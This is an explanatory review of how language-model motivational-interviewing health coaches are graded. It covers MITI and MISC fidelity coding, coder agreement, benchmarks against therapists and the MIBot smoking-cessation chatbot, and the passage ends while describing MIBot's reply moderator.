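# Language-model health coaches: fidelity to motivational interviewing and what users prefer

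## What is motivational interviewing, and how is a coach graded on it?

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that helps people resolve ambivalence about a change by voicing their own reasons for making it. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it from the 1980s onwards, at first for people with drinking problems. Practitioners now also use it for smoking, diet, physical activity and diabetes care, among other things. Clinics are short of the training and time MI requires, which explains much of the interest in using software to deliver it. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold this kind of conversation.

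Researchers judge these coaches in two main ways. In one, trained experts read the transcript and grade the coach's fidelity, meaning how closely it follows the principles and techniques of MI. In the other, users rate how helpful or empathic the coach seemed. The two ratings may disagree because they measure different things. Neither group can tell from a single session whether the person will still be walking or off cigarettes six months later.

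### How the conversation works

It is normal to feel ambivalent when you want two things that conflict. A man with a desk job may want to be fitter but also want to sit down when he gets home. If a counsellor tells him he ought to walk more, he will probably respond with reasons not to, such as the weather, his knees or his long day. MI practitioners call the urge to correct and fix people the righting reflex, and they train themselves out of it. They assume that people talk themselves into or out of a change, so the counsellor should arrange the conversation so that the client makes the arguments for change.

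The counsellor draws out change talk, which is what a client says in favour of changing ("I slept better when I was walking"). The counsellor also avoids lingering on sustain talk, the client's reasons for staying the same ("I'm shattered by six o'clock").

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the four processes of an MI session and a language-model coach built around them. The counsellor begins by engaging the client, which means building enough trust for the rest of the session. In focusing, the two settle on what the client might change. Evoking is the process that most distinguishes MI from friendly listening. The counsellor looks for talk about desire, ability, reasons and need, and then for the firmer language of commitment and of steps already under way. In planning, they turn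 this into specific actions for the client to take. Clients do not always go through the processes in order, and the coach returns from planning to evoking when a user starts to doubt the goal.

The basic skills are open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries, which trainers abbreviate to OARS. An open question leaves room for an answer the counsellor did not expect, while a closed question calls for a yes or no, a number or a fact. An affirmation names something good about the client and should be specific. "You kept that up through a whole winter" is better than "Well done".

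A reflection gives back what the client said, either restating it (a simple reflection) or adding meaning (a complex one). If a woman complains that everybody nags her about smoking, a simple reflection would be "People keep bringing it up." A complex one would be "You'd like this to be your decision and not theirs," which she has not quite said. Complex reflections are guesses and can be wrong, but a good one shows the client that the counsellor has understood more than the literal words. In a summary, the counsellor chooses several things the client has said and brings them together.

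MI practitioners may give advice, but they need permission first, because unasked advice casts the counsellor as the expert and leaves the client to submit or resist. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) recognises three forms of permission: the client asks what to do, the counsellor asks whether a suggestion would be welcome, or the counsellor words the advice so that the client can freely ignore it. One permission can cover several minutes, but it may lapse if the counsellor changes the topic or starts prescribing a plan.

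A small change in wording can turn neutral information into persuasion. In one example, a clinician says that cardiac rehabilitation is the best choice for most people in the client's situation, and coders treat this as neutral information. If the clinician says it is the best choice "for you", coders treat it as persuasion, which counts against the clinician. If the clinician also asks what the client thinks of the option, the same advice becomes persuasion with permission, which is not penalized. So a chatbot loses no marks for giving advice when a user asks "what should I do?", but it does lose marks for volunteering a seven-day exercise plan.

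### Grading with the MITI

To grade coaches formally, researchers have mostly used two schemes from the University of New Mexico. The shorter one, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), covers only the counsellor's side of the session. The coder must know the change goal in advance, such as "walk more", and then codes a random segment of about 20 minutes.

Part of the coder's job is to count the kinds of things the counsellor says. The coder splits the counsellor's speech into utterances, each a complete thought, and gives each utterance at most one of ten codes: giving information, persuading, persuading with permission, question, simple reflection, complex reflection, affirmation, seeking collaboration, emphasising autonomy and confronting. Greetings, remarks about the agenda and vague encouragement get no code.

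The other part of the grading relies on the coder's judgement. The coder gives four global ratings from 1 to 5, starting at 3 and moving up or down based on an overall impression. Cultivating Change Talk measures how actively the counsellor encourages the client's own case for change. A counsellor scores well on Softening Sustain Talk by not dwelling on the client's case against change. Partnership ranges from a counsellor who acts as the expert throughout to one who lets the client's contributions shape the session. Empathy measures how well the counsellor grasps the client's point of view, and a 5 requires understanding what the client means but has not said. Moyers, Rowell and colleagues (2016), in *The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)*, explain that the ratings for attention to client language were new in the fourth version, and that scores from earlier versions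 are not comparable.

From these the coder computes the summary scores that papers usually report:

| MITI 4.2.1 summary score | Formula | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | (Partnership + Empathy) / 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical | (Cultivating Change Talk + Softening Sustain Talk) / 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | complex / all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | all reflections / all questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |
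| Total MI-adherent | seeking collaboration + affirmations + emphasising autonomy | none | none |
| Total MI non-adherent | confronting + persuading | none | none |

Moyers and colleagues state that these thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack validity data, and they advise using them alongside other evidence. A claim that a model "reached good competence" is therefore weaker than it sounds. Fischer, in a thesis that reanalyses recordings from the American alcohol-treatment trial Project MATCH, notes that human practitioners rarely meet the full criteria and that clients have changed for the better even where ratings were substandard, so meeting the thresholds does not correspond to a known amount of benefit.

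Papers also restate the thresholds loosely. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) defines a fair global score in its abstract as above 3.5 and a good one as above 4. Its methods section follows the manual and sets the fair threshold for the technical score at 3. A coach with a technical score of 3.2 would therefore meet the fair threshold in the methods section but not the one in the abstract.

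Two features of the global ratings matter for the comparison with users. A counsellor can score highly for softening sustain talk even if the client never offers any, so a high score is easier to get with an easy client or a volunteer playing one. Moyers and colleagues also warn that a session weak on change talk may still be highly empathic and clinically appropriate. A user could feel well understood in such a session even though its technical score was low.

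### Grading with the MISC

The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) is older and more detailed, and it also covers the client. *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) recommends three passes through each recording: one for global ratings on a seven-point scale, one for the counsellor's behaviour and one for the client's. It divides counsellor behaviour into fifteen categories and subdivides four of them, so coders must separate open from closed questions, and advice given with permission from advice given without it. Coders typically need 40 hours of training before they agree well enough with one another. This training time is one reason researchers have tried auto-raters, language models that do the coding instead of people.

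The MISC sorts much of what a counsellor does into MI-consistent and MI-inconsistent. In version 2.1 the consistent list has affirmations, reflections, open questions, reframing, support, emphasis on the client's control, and advice with permission. On the inconsistent list are confronting, directing, warning, and giving advice or raising a concern without permission. Everything else is neutral in effect, including information, closed questions and small talk. The usual summary is a percentage:

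MI-consistent % = consistent / (consistent + inconsistent)

Coders also compute the client's share of change talk. Houck, Moyers and colleagues define this in *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5* as change talk divided by the sum of change talk and sustain talk. The summary-score sections of both MISC manuals give formulas but no pass marks.

The same sentence can be coded differently under the two schemes. "Good for you" is an affirmation in MISC 2.1 and so counts as MI-consistent. MITI coders ignore unspecific praise, and they normally stop crediting an affirmation that the counsellor has already repeated two or three times. MISC coders credit sympathy ("That must have been difficult") as support, but MITI coders give it no credit. A coder who cannot decide whether a summary is a simple or a complex reflection should call it complex under MISC 2.1 and simple under the MITI.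 A chatbot that praises, sympathises and summarises in every message will therefore look better under the MISC than under the MITI.

Miller and colleagues say that coders should never work from a transcript alone, because too much is lost without tone, inflection and pace. This objection has little force for a typed chat, because the user never heard a voice either. It matters more when researchers compare a chatbot's text with the transcript of a spoken session, as Jha and colleagues did with 34 clinical recordings, because transcription removes the psychiatrist's tone but takes nothing from the chatbot's text.

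### One session and its several scores

In a hypothetical session, a coach talks with a woman who wants to walk more after work. The coach sends ten messages, each containing one utterance.

Four of the coach's ten utterances are open questions, such as "What makes you think about walking just now?" Two are simple reflections ("You're tired when you get home") and one is a complex reflection ("You miss being someone who is out every day"). One is an affirmation: "You kept walking through a whole winter, which took persistence." One gives the information that guidelines recommend 150 minutes of moderate activity a week. The last is unsolicited advice: "You should put your shoes by the door and go before dinner."

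Three reflections and four questions give a reflection-to-question ratio of 0.75, below the MITI's threshold of 1:1 for "fair". One of the three reflections is complex, which is 33% and below the "fair" threshold of 40%. There is one MI-adherent behaviour and one non-adherent behaviour, and the MITI sets no threshold for either total. The coder would have to judge the four global ratings from the whole conversation, because the counts don't determine them.

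So on the MITI's two behaviour-based thresholds this coach is not yet fair. Its "MI-consistent" percentage sounds much better, and how much better depends on the formula:

| Rule for the percentage | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral utterances stay in the total and earn nothing | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Neutral utterances drop out (MISC 2.1, open questions) | 8 / 9 | 89% |
| Neutral utterances count as acceptable | 9 / 10 | 90% |
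| MISC 2.1, if all four questions are closed | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| MISC 2.5, shorter list of consistent codes | 1 / 2 | 50% |

In the MISC manuals, the percentage of utterances consistent with motivational interviewing excludes neutral utterances. A paper that divides by all utterances, or counts neutral ones as consistent, uses a formula that isn't in those manuals. The MITI 4.2.1 manual has no such percentage.

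The 50% comes from the shorter of two lists of consistent codes that Houck and colleagues give in version 2.5. The longer list includes reflections and open questions. The shorter one is for researchers who study the order of events in a session, and it leaves those codes out because these researchers usually analyse them separately. With the shorter list, our coach's score is based on one affirmation and one push. The manual swaps the two lists' abbreviations between heading and text, so a paper that cites "MICO" from version 2.5 could mean either list.

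Small choices by the coach change the other scores just as much. If one of the two simple reflections had been complex, the share of complex reflections would have risen from 33% to 67%, from below fair to well above good. The ratio of reflections to questions also depends on how the coach divides its text into messages. MITI coders give at most one question code and one reflection code per volley, an uninterrupted stretch of counsellor speech that in a chat amounts to one message. If our coach had put its four questions into two messages and sent its three reflections separately, the ratio would have been 3 to 2, above the fair mark of 1:1, though the share of complex reflections would still have been too low at 33%. A chatbot that puts one genuine reflection and one question in every message scores exactly 1:1, however long the chat lasts. Ratios from short chats, or from coaches that write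 long messages, are therefore somewhat suspect.

### The users' side

Users rate coaches through questionnaires. The most clinical is CARE (Consultation and Relational Empathy), which has ten items on a clinician's empathy and a maximum score of 50. Patients rate, among other things, how well the clinician listened, understood their concerns, showed compassion, explained things clearly and made a plan with them. The Client Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing (CEMI) is closer to what experts assess. Clients report how MI-like the session felt, for instance whether the counsellor helped them talk about changing. Working-alliance items cover the bond between user and coach and their agreement on goals and how to reach them.

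Many chatbot studies use shorter, more ad hoc measures, in which users rate a few statements about satisfaction, usability or engagement right after the chat. In a typical example, Shenoi and colleagues gave participants a short survey on alliance, relevance, language, empathy, engagement, usability and motivation after each session of about 20 minutes, and a single MI expert coded the transcripts with the MISC.

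MITI coders and patients mean different things by "empathy". MITI coders rate only the coach's effort to understand the client's perspective and convey that understanding, and must not count sympathy, warmth or support as empathy. Patients filling in CARE give credit for compassion, clear explanation and a plan. A MITI coder records explanation as neutral information and may mark the coach down for imposing a plan. A chatbot that is warm, clear and full of unrequested suggestions could therefore score well with users and poorly with MITI coders, even if both groups rate it correctly.

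The readiness ruler is a set of self-ratings from 0 to 10 of how important the change is to the person, how confident they are of success, and how ready they feel. Researchers who give it before and after a session treat a rise in the ratings as a sign that the session worked. This makes it a surrogate outcome, a quick measure used in place of the slower outcome that matters, which here is a change in behaviour.

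Counsellors also ask ruler questions during the conversation. Miller and colleagues class "On a scale from 0-10 how motivated are you to quit?" as a closed question because it allows only a restricted range of answers. Replacing one of our coach's open questions with a ruler question therefore lowers its MISC 2.1 percentage from 89% to 88% (7 of 8), even though ruler questions are a standard tool of the method. Coders also classify the client's answer. In the examples of Houck and colleagues, a 6 for confidence is change talk, a 3 is sustain talk and a 5 is neutral.

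### When coders disagree

A grade is worth little if a second expert would have given another, so careful studies have two or more people code the same material and report how well they agree. Raw percentages mislead here, because coders who mostly use one category will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two coders sort items into categories:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose two coders sort 100 utterances, each calls 80 of them MI-consistent, and they agree on 84. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. Kappa is then 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50, well below the raw agreement of 84%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call anything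 above about 0.6 substantial.

Kappa differs most from percent agreement when a code is rare. If two coders each mark two utterances out of 100 as confrontation but pick different ones, they still agree on 96% of the utterances. Their kappa is about zero, which is appropriate because they did not agree on a single confrontation.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders. Observed agreement is the share of coder pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. The same formula corrects for chance, but p_e is calculated by taking each category's share of all the coders' ratings, squaring it, and adding up the squares.

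For scores on a scale, such as global ratings or the number of reflections in a session, researchers measure agreement between coders with the intraclass correlation. The version that measures agreement on the actual numbers divides the variance between sessions by the total variance, which also includes systematic differences between coders and leftover noise. A value near 1 means that the scores differ mostly because the sessions do. The result also depends on the mix of sessions, and including obviously bad ones tends to raise it by widening the spread of scores. Jha and colleagues report good to excellent agreement between their two coders, except on rarer codes such as seeking collaboration. Of the 100 transcripts behind that result, 15 came from a model instructed to play a directive, lecturing therapist, so that the coders would have some bad practice to rate.

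Coders can agree on the totals for a session without agreeing on individual utterances. Two people might each count four reflections but have four different utterances in mind. *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity* compares the two levels in MISC coding from five randomised trials on alcohol and drugs, and finds that reliability is generally higher for session totals than for individual utterances. Studies that report only the totals therefore probably overstate somewhat how well their coders agree.

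### How often anyone checked

Although these tools for grading fidelity exist, most builders of MI chatbots had not used them by early 2025. Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025), in *New Doc on the Block*, searched five databases for studies from January 2018 to February 2025 in which an AI system used MI techniques to change a health behaviour. From 1,001 records they kept 15 studies, only 6 of which had assessed fidelity in any structured way.

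Karve and colleagues did not set a high bar for what counted as a fidelity check, accepting expert review against preset criteria as well as coding with a validated scheme. Jha and colleagues, who cite the same 6 of 15, complain that researchers who do check fidelity tend to prefer an expert's overall rating to the MITI. The review's conclusion of "moderate to high alignment" with MI therefore combines quite different kinds of grades. Many more studies reported positive findings on feasibility or acceptability, 13 of the 15 according to the review's abstract and all 15 according to its results section.

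Only four of these systems used large language models. Nine were rule-based chatbots, which follow a script. Six of the studies dealt with smoking, and three were randomised trials. In two of the four language-model studies, one on opioid use in pregnancy and one on generating complex reflections, experts rated the model's output and no users took part, so the experts' ratings can't be compared with users' views. Three of the 15 studies reported significant changes in behaviour.

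## How do experts grade language models' replies in motivational interviewing?

Experts have mostly graded MI chatbots without real clients. Researchers usually take the transcript of an existing session, delete the counsellor's lines and have a language model write new ones, leaving the client's lines unchanged. This is cheap and puts nobody at risk, and the scores are easy to compare because every model responds to the same client lines. In a few studies, researchers or MI practitioners have instead played the client for a whole session. Models have done considerably better at filling in a transcript than at running a session.

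### The benchmark on clinical transcripts

The most thorough grading is a benchmark published in March 2026 by Jha and colleagues from an addiction unit in Bengaluru, India. They tested three proprietary models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3) and seven with downloadable weights (Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and two Nemotron models derived from Llama). Each model received a long prompt that explained the spirit, processes and skills of MI and warned against ending every reply with a question. It then wrote the counsellor's lines one at a time. Before each line, it received the conversation so far with the human counsellor's actual replies instead of its own.

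The team first assembled 96 short transcripts about alcohol or tobacco from training videos and memories of past clients. To provide a strong human comparison for the models, the lead author, an addiction psychiatrist, rewrote the counsellor's lines as well as she could, with no time pressure. She and a clinical psychologist then coded the transcripts with MITI without being told which counsellor had produced each one, although she may well have recognised her own lines.

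On these transcripts, all ten models reached "good" on the technical and relational scores and on the share of complex reflections, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 had a median ratio of reflections to questions above 2, the threshold for "good". According to the abstract, all ten models showed at least fair competence across the MITI measures, but according to the results section, two of the open models did not. No model was coded as confronting or as persuading without permission. The psychiatrist made the most MI-adherent statements (affirming, seeking collaboration, emphasising autonomy), followed by Grok 3. Most of the other models made few, which concerns Jha and colleagues because they regard these statements as the most likely to draw out change talk.

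The more demanding material was 34 recorded sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and 30 patients, mostly about alcohol or opioids. Here the team used only the three models that had ranked best:

| 34 clinical sessions | Psychiatrist | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 1.2 (fair) | 2.8 to 8.7 (good) |
| Complex reflections | 39% (just below fair) | 96% to 99% (good) |
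| Median words per utterance | 7 | 27 (Gemini), about 45 (Grok, Gemma) |

All three models also scored above 4 on the global ratings. In a ranking that combined the scores, Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

Judging by the word counts, the models' lead may overstate their skill. In a live session, a counsellor often says "yeah" or "okay" and lets the patient carry on. MITI coders give such remarks no code, but they credit a model that writes a full reflection at the same point. Jha and colleagues concede that the models' lead may therefore be a measurement artefact. Their ranking adds to the problem by averaging ranks on five measures, two of which reward reflections and only one of which penalises length.

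The team also asked two other psychiatrists to guess whether a human or a model had written the counsellor's lines in the 96 rewritten transcripts. They were right 56% of the time, although they knew that two-thirds of the transcripts came from models and could have scored 67% by answering "AI" every time. They mistook 51% of the human transcripts for AI, and they hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.11). So the models' replies pass for a psychiatrist's in writing, but the human lines in these transcripts were polished prose too, unlike the seven-word utterances in the clinical sessions.

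### Two comparisons without expert graders

Two other studies compare a model's replies with those of human therapists, but their scores came from software rather than experts.

In *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, which tells a model to reason step by step before it replies. They used AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 transcribed MI demonstrations, some of which show poor practice. They trained a classifier to distinguish high-quality sessions from low-quality ones, then used it to rate GPT-4. They call the resulting rating "user-perceived quality", but no users rated GPT-4's replies.

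GPT-4 gave less advice without permission with the reasoning prompt than with the ordinary prompt. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.258), which most researchers would call small. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-4 also gave less such advice than the therapists, by a larger margin (d = −0.478). Even with the ordinary prompt, it gave less than the therapists here (d = −0.234), although it often volunteered advice in other studies.

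The classifier rated overall quality as high in 52.7% of the therapists' cases, 38.5% of those for ordinary GPT-4, and 46.8% of those for GPT-4 with the reasoning prompt, so the prompt closed somewhat more than half of the gap. The abstract gives an odds ratio of 1.21 for the remaining shortfall, but in the results that figure compares the two versions of GPT-4, and the ratio against therapists is 0.81. GPT-4 with the prompt still scored slightly below the therapists, as the abstract concludes, so "therapist-level" in the title is somewhat overstated.

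It is also doubtful how much of the improvement reflects better counselling. The classifier had learned to give lower scores for apostrophes and commas, among other things, and Huang and colleagues based their prompt on its list of features. The prompt told GPT-4 to use fewer apostrophes, and their use fell (d = −0.732), nearly three times the change in unrequested advice. GPT-4 may therefore have scored higher because of punctuation. The prompted version did worse than both the therapists and ordinary GPT-4 on directive language and on raising concerns without permission. The human benchmark is also questionable. The team had used GPT-4 to enlarge the collection from 133 dialogues to 598, so GPT-4 may have written some of the replies attributed to therapists.

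In the other study, *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), Teferra, Huang and colleagues took 154 sessions from YouTube and other websites and had a model write an alternative to each of the 3,706 therapist turns. They call the model GPT-4o, but the version they list, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, is the smaller GPT-4o mini. They chose the sessions partly through a review based on the MITI, but did not apply the MITI to the model's replies.

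Teferra and colleagues used two automatic measures instead. Cosine similarity compares the model's reply with the therapist's by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation; the average was 0.29. DeepEval scores how well a reply fits the conversation from 0 to 1, and its average was 0.72. They conclude that the replies were appropriate in context but worded differently from the therapists'. The correlation between the two measures across turns was −0.01, so they detect different things.

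Neither score is strong evidence about fidelity. There are many good ways to answer a client's remark, so a second MI expert's reply might also have scored 0.29 against the first expert's. The study did not make that comparison or score replies taken from the wrong conversation, so it is hard to tell whether a DeepEval score of 0.72 is good or bad. Teferra and colleagues say that the scores are not clinical thresholds.

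Teferra and colleagues' more useful finding comes from reading the model's replies that least matched the therapists'. At those points the therapists were often clarifying something or ending the session, while the model kept empathising and reflecting. This may also explain why both scores fell very slightly as sessions went on. The researchers suggest that the model was losing track of long conversations. It cannot have been building on its own mistakes, because the conversation it was given always contained the therapist's earlier replies, not its own.

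### When someone plays the client

An early study used both designs on the same system. In *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling*, Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues (2024) built an animated counsellor, Dr. Anderson, on the March 2024 version of GPT-4. The agent spoke and users typed their answers. The prompt included a government summary of MI and limited each reply to 150 characters, so users didn't get the long paragraphs that other models produce.

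The researchers first had GPT-4 replace the counsellor's lines in 12 good AnnoMI sessions about alcohol, and coded the results with the MITI. GPT-4 and the human counsellors had similar reflection-to-question ratios (1.86 and 1.87). Of the behaviours coded as adherent or non-adherent, 94% of GPT-4's and 96% of the humans' were adherent. A larger share of GPT-4's reflections were complex (63% against 52%). Forty laypeople who were shown single replies from such sessions also rated GPT-4's higher than the humans', at 5.5 against 4.4 out of 7 for language and safety combined.

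Eight people with professional MI experience each played two clients for about ten minutes at a time. One client was a retired soldier who drank cheap whiskey out of loneliness. The experts rated statements about the agent, such as that its replies were appropriate for MI, at about 6 out of 7 on average. Empathy scored lowest, at 5.6. Steenstra and colleagues report that the agent scored above the "basic therapeutic threshold", but they had set this threshold themselves, at the midpoint of the scale.

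In interviews afterwards, the experts were more critical. They liked how the agent asked permission and went along with resistance, but found that it relied too much on complex reflections, the measure on which GPT-4 had beaten the human counsellors in the transcripts. One expert said that a steady run of them can leave a person feeling that nobody is listening. The experts also complained that the agent misjudged how ready a client was to change. It suggested that one "client" drink less before the client had agreed that drinking was a problem. It also tended to end the session as soon as the client accepted some small change, without helping to plan it or asking how confident the client felt.

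Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, also graded whole conversations, in Chinese. They fine-tuned (further trained) three small open models (Baichuan2-7B-Chat, ChatGLM-4-9B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Chinese-Chat-v2) on 2,000 counselling dialogues that GPT-4 had rewritten in the style of MI. Two researchers held ten conversations with each model, playing clients who wanted to lose weight, sleep better or use their phones less, among other goals. For comparison, the team translated 30 AnnoMI dialogues into Chinese. Two graduate students coded all 60 dialogues with the MITI, without being told which were which. They had trained in two online sessions, and their kappa in practice coding was 0.69.

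| MITI score | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM-4 | Llama 3 | Human counsellors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 3.94 | 4.00 | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Relational | 3.61 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Complex reflections | 31% | 24% | 26% | 37% |
| Reflections per question | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

The models' global scores were level with those of the human counsellors, but these scores distinguish poorly between sessions. The ChatGLM-4 model received 4 on all four ratings in every one of its ten conversations, while the human sessions varied widely. The behaviour counts are more informative. All three models fell short of the 40% threshold for complex reflections, as did the human counsellors. The models also persuaded without permission between 2.3 and 3.8 times per conversation, compared with 1.6 times for the humans. Because the humans said more (about 1,400 words a session, against 800 to 900), the models'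 rate per word was roughly two to four times as high. Hu and colleagues describe such behaviour as infrequent in both groups.

We don't know whether fine-tuning improved fidelity, because nobody applied the MITI to the original models. The fine-tuned models matched the reference replies more closely than the originals did on automatic measures of word overlap, but those references came from dialogues rewritten by GPT-4. The MITI scores show that small models trained this way can hold a passable MI conversation with a cooperative researcher.

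### What a borrowed conversation hides

One exchange from the clinical sessions of Jha and colleagues shows why the two designs give different results. When a patient described his father's morning drinking, the psychiatrist asked whether he had not wanted to do that himself. The patient replied that he had not smoked or drunk until he graduated, because he was more into sports. The psychiatrist said only "Okay." Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply at the same point was a reflection that the patient had made "a very conscious choice to go in a completely different direction".

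Under the MITI, Gemini's line counts as a complex reflection, while the psychiatrist's counts as one question, with the "Okay" left uncoded. But the psychiatrist's question led the patient to mention the sports and the years without alcohol. At that point in the conversation, Gemini's line was another reflection on how disturbing the father's drinking was, and we can't know how the patient would have responded to it.

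When a model fills in replies in a transcript, a competent counsellor has always steered the conversation already. The model never has to choose the topic, detect that the client has lost interest, recover from a bad guess or decide when to start planning. It also can't irritate the client by reflecting too many times in a row, because the client's next line is already fixed. That fixed line can also lower a model's score, because a good question goes unanswered if the client's next line responds to something else. On balance, the design probably raises scores, since scores from whole sessions are mostly lower.

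Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MIThinker*, give the starkest example. They let GPT-4o, with only a plain description of the MI task, run complete sessions with simulated clients, and a classifier coded the replies:

| Study and model | Conversation | Reflections per question (model / human) | Complex reflections (model / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Gemma 3 | Borrowed | 2.8–8.7 / 1.2 | 96–99% / 39% |
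| Steenstra and colleagues: GPT-4 | Borrowed | 1.86 / 1.87 | 63% / 52% |
| Hu and colleagues: three fine-tuned models | Model's own | 1.11–1.27 / 1.44 | 24–31% / 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: GPT-4o, plain prompt | Model's own | 0.28 / 1.28 | 19% / 51% |

A ratio of 0.28 means more than three questions for every reflection, which is closer to an intake form than to MI. The rows differ in model, prompt, language and coder as well as in design, so design cannot account for the whole gap. Prompting clearly matters. When Yang and colleagues added a small model that writes notes on the client's state of mind and a suitable strategy before each reply, GPT-4o's ratio rose to 1.17 and its share of complex reflections to 63%, both close to human practice. Its global scores, which GPT-4o itself assigned, improved much less, from between 2.5 and 2.9 to just over 3, while good human sessions scored about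 4.

Other whole-session results are similar. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors and averaged 2.5 on the technical score and 2.7 on the relational score, both below "fair". Shenoi and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, one of the ten models in Jha and colleagues' benchmark, to coach volunteers. It had a median of 0.84 reflections per question, even with a workflow that guided it through the stages of MI.

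### The age of the models

Newer models have superseded all of those named here. The most recent are the ones that Jha and colleagues picked from a public leaderboard at the end of May 2025, and none of these studies graded a model released in 2026. A study's publication date is a poor guide to how recent its models are. In *Testing Empathy in Machines*, a conference abstract from July 2026, Rodrigues, Azenha and colleagues tested "leading" models on a single scripted conversation about drinking less. Those models included GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, both about three years old or more by then.

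Many studies also still test single replies. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Chatbot to Enhance HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis*, from February 2026, reports scores for 296 answers to researchers' prompts, in English and Spanish, on measures that include the spirit of MI. All 296 passed the safety check. Newer models may well write better single replies than older ones, but the older ones were already good at that. The older models were weak at running a session, and experts have not graded the 2026 models on that skill.

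## What have smoking-cessation chatbots shown?

In most of the gradings so far, the client was a transcript or a researcher playing a part. Engineers and clinicians at the University of Toronto and the city's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health have instead tested their chatbot, MIBot, on more than 500 people who smoke. They want to move ambivalent smokers towards deciding to quit, so their main outcome is the confidence question on the readiness ruler, which asks how sure people are that they would succeed if they stopped now. They chose it because earlier research found that confidence predicts quitting better than the ruler's other two questions.

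### Scripted questions, generated reflections

*A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested four versions of MIBot on 349 smokers. Every version asked five scripted questions: what people liked most about smoking, what they liked least, what they would change, what that change would look like, and what steps it would take. The first version (4.7) answered each reply with only "Thank you". The other three gave a reflection written by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that the team had fine-tuned on good examples. Version 5.1 had a better reflection generator than 5.0, and version 5.2 also asked follow-up questions.

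Under a strict rating scheme, only 55% of the improved generator's reflections were consistent with MI, so the team added a second network to filter out bad ones. Some still got through. When one smoker said that going cold turkey was the best approach, MIBot replied, "A smoker can't really do that."

A week later, average confidence had risen by 1.0 point among people whom the chatbot answered only with "Thank you", and by 1.2 to 1.3 among those who got reflections. The difference was not significant, and Brown and colleagues conclude that asking the questions produced most of the gain. Reflections made the chatbot seem more empathic, with CARE scores of 31.5 for version 4.7 and 36.2 for version 5.2. Version 5.2 was also the only one with significant rises in both importance and readiness. About 70% of participants said they had cut down in some way, including 71% of those who were only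 thanked. The team recruited the four groups at different times and did not randomise anyone, so small differences between groups are weak evidence that one version worked better than another.

GPT-2 could reflect only the smoker's latest answer. In *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 to link that answer to something the person had said earlier. If a smoker has complained of bad breath and later says they want to smoke less, the reflection might connect the two. The team generated 150 such reflections for 50 old MIBot transcripts, and three raters judged 132 (88%) acceptable. They did not show the reflections to smokers, and they thought the method would still need an automatic checker.

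Users' expectations were changing too. The team tested version 5.2 in November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT's release, and tested the same version again in May 2023 with new recruits. *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* (2025) reports that the second group was less satisfied and rated the chatbot as less empathic. So a chatbot's CARE score depends partly on what other chatbots people have used.

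### Handing the conversation to GPT-4o

In the next version, 6.3A, a language model wrote everything the chatbot said. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) began with a three-line prompt telling GPT-4o to act as a skilled MI counsellor. They tested the chatbot on smokers simulated by another copy of GPT-4o and on colleagues pretending to smoke. Every two weeks, the engineers and MI clinicians read the transcripts together and revised the prompt.

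The clinicians objected that the chatbot talked too much, used difficult words and assumed things about the person's smoking. It also brought up smoking before building rapport and moved to planning too soon. The final prompt tells it to open with friendly conversation, keep replies short and give no advice without permission. Under this prompt, it should hold off planning until it sees signs of readiness, such as more change talk and less sustain talk. It should then ask if there is anything else to discuss before summarising and asking permission to plan. If the person becomes defensive, it should go back to evoking.

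Three more copies of GPT-4o monitored each conversation:

- The moderator checked every reply before the smoker saw it, looking for encouragement to self-harm or to carry on smoking. The team made it oversensitive on purpose. If it flagged a reply, the counsellor model wrote another, up to five times. Four attempts were always enough.
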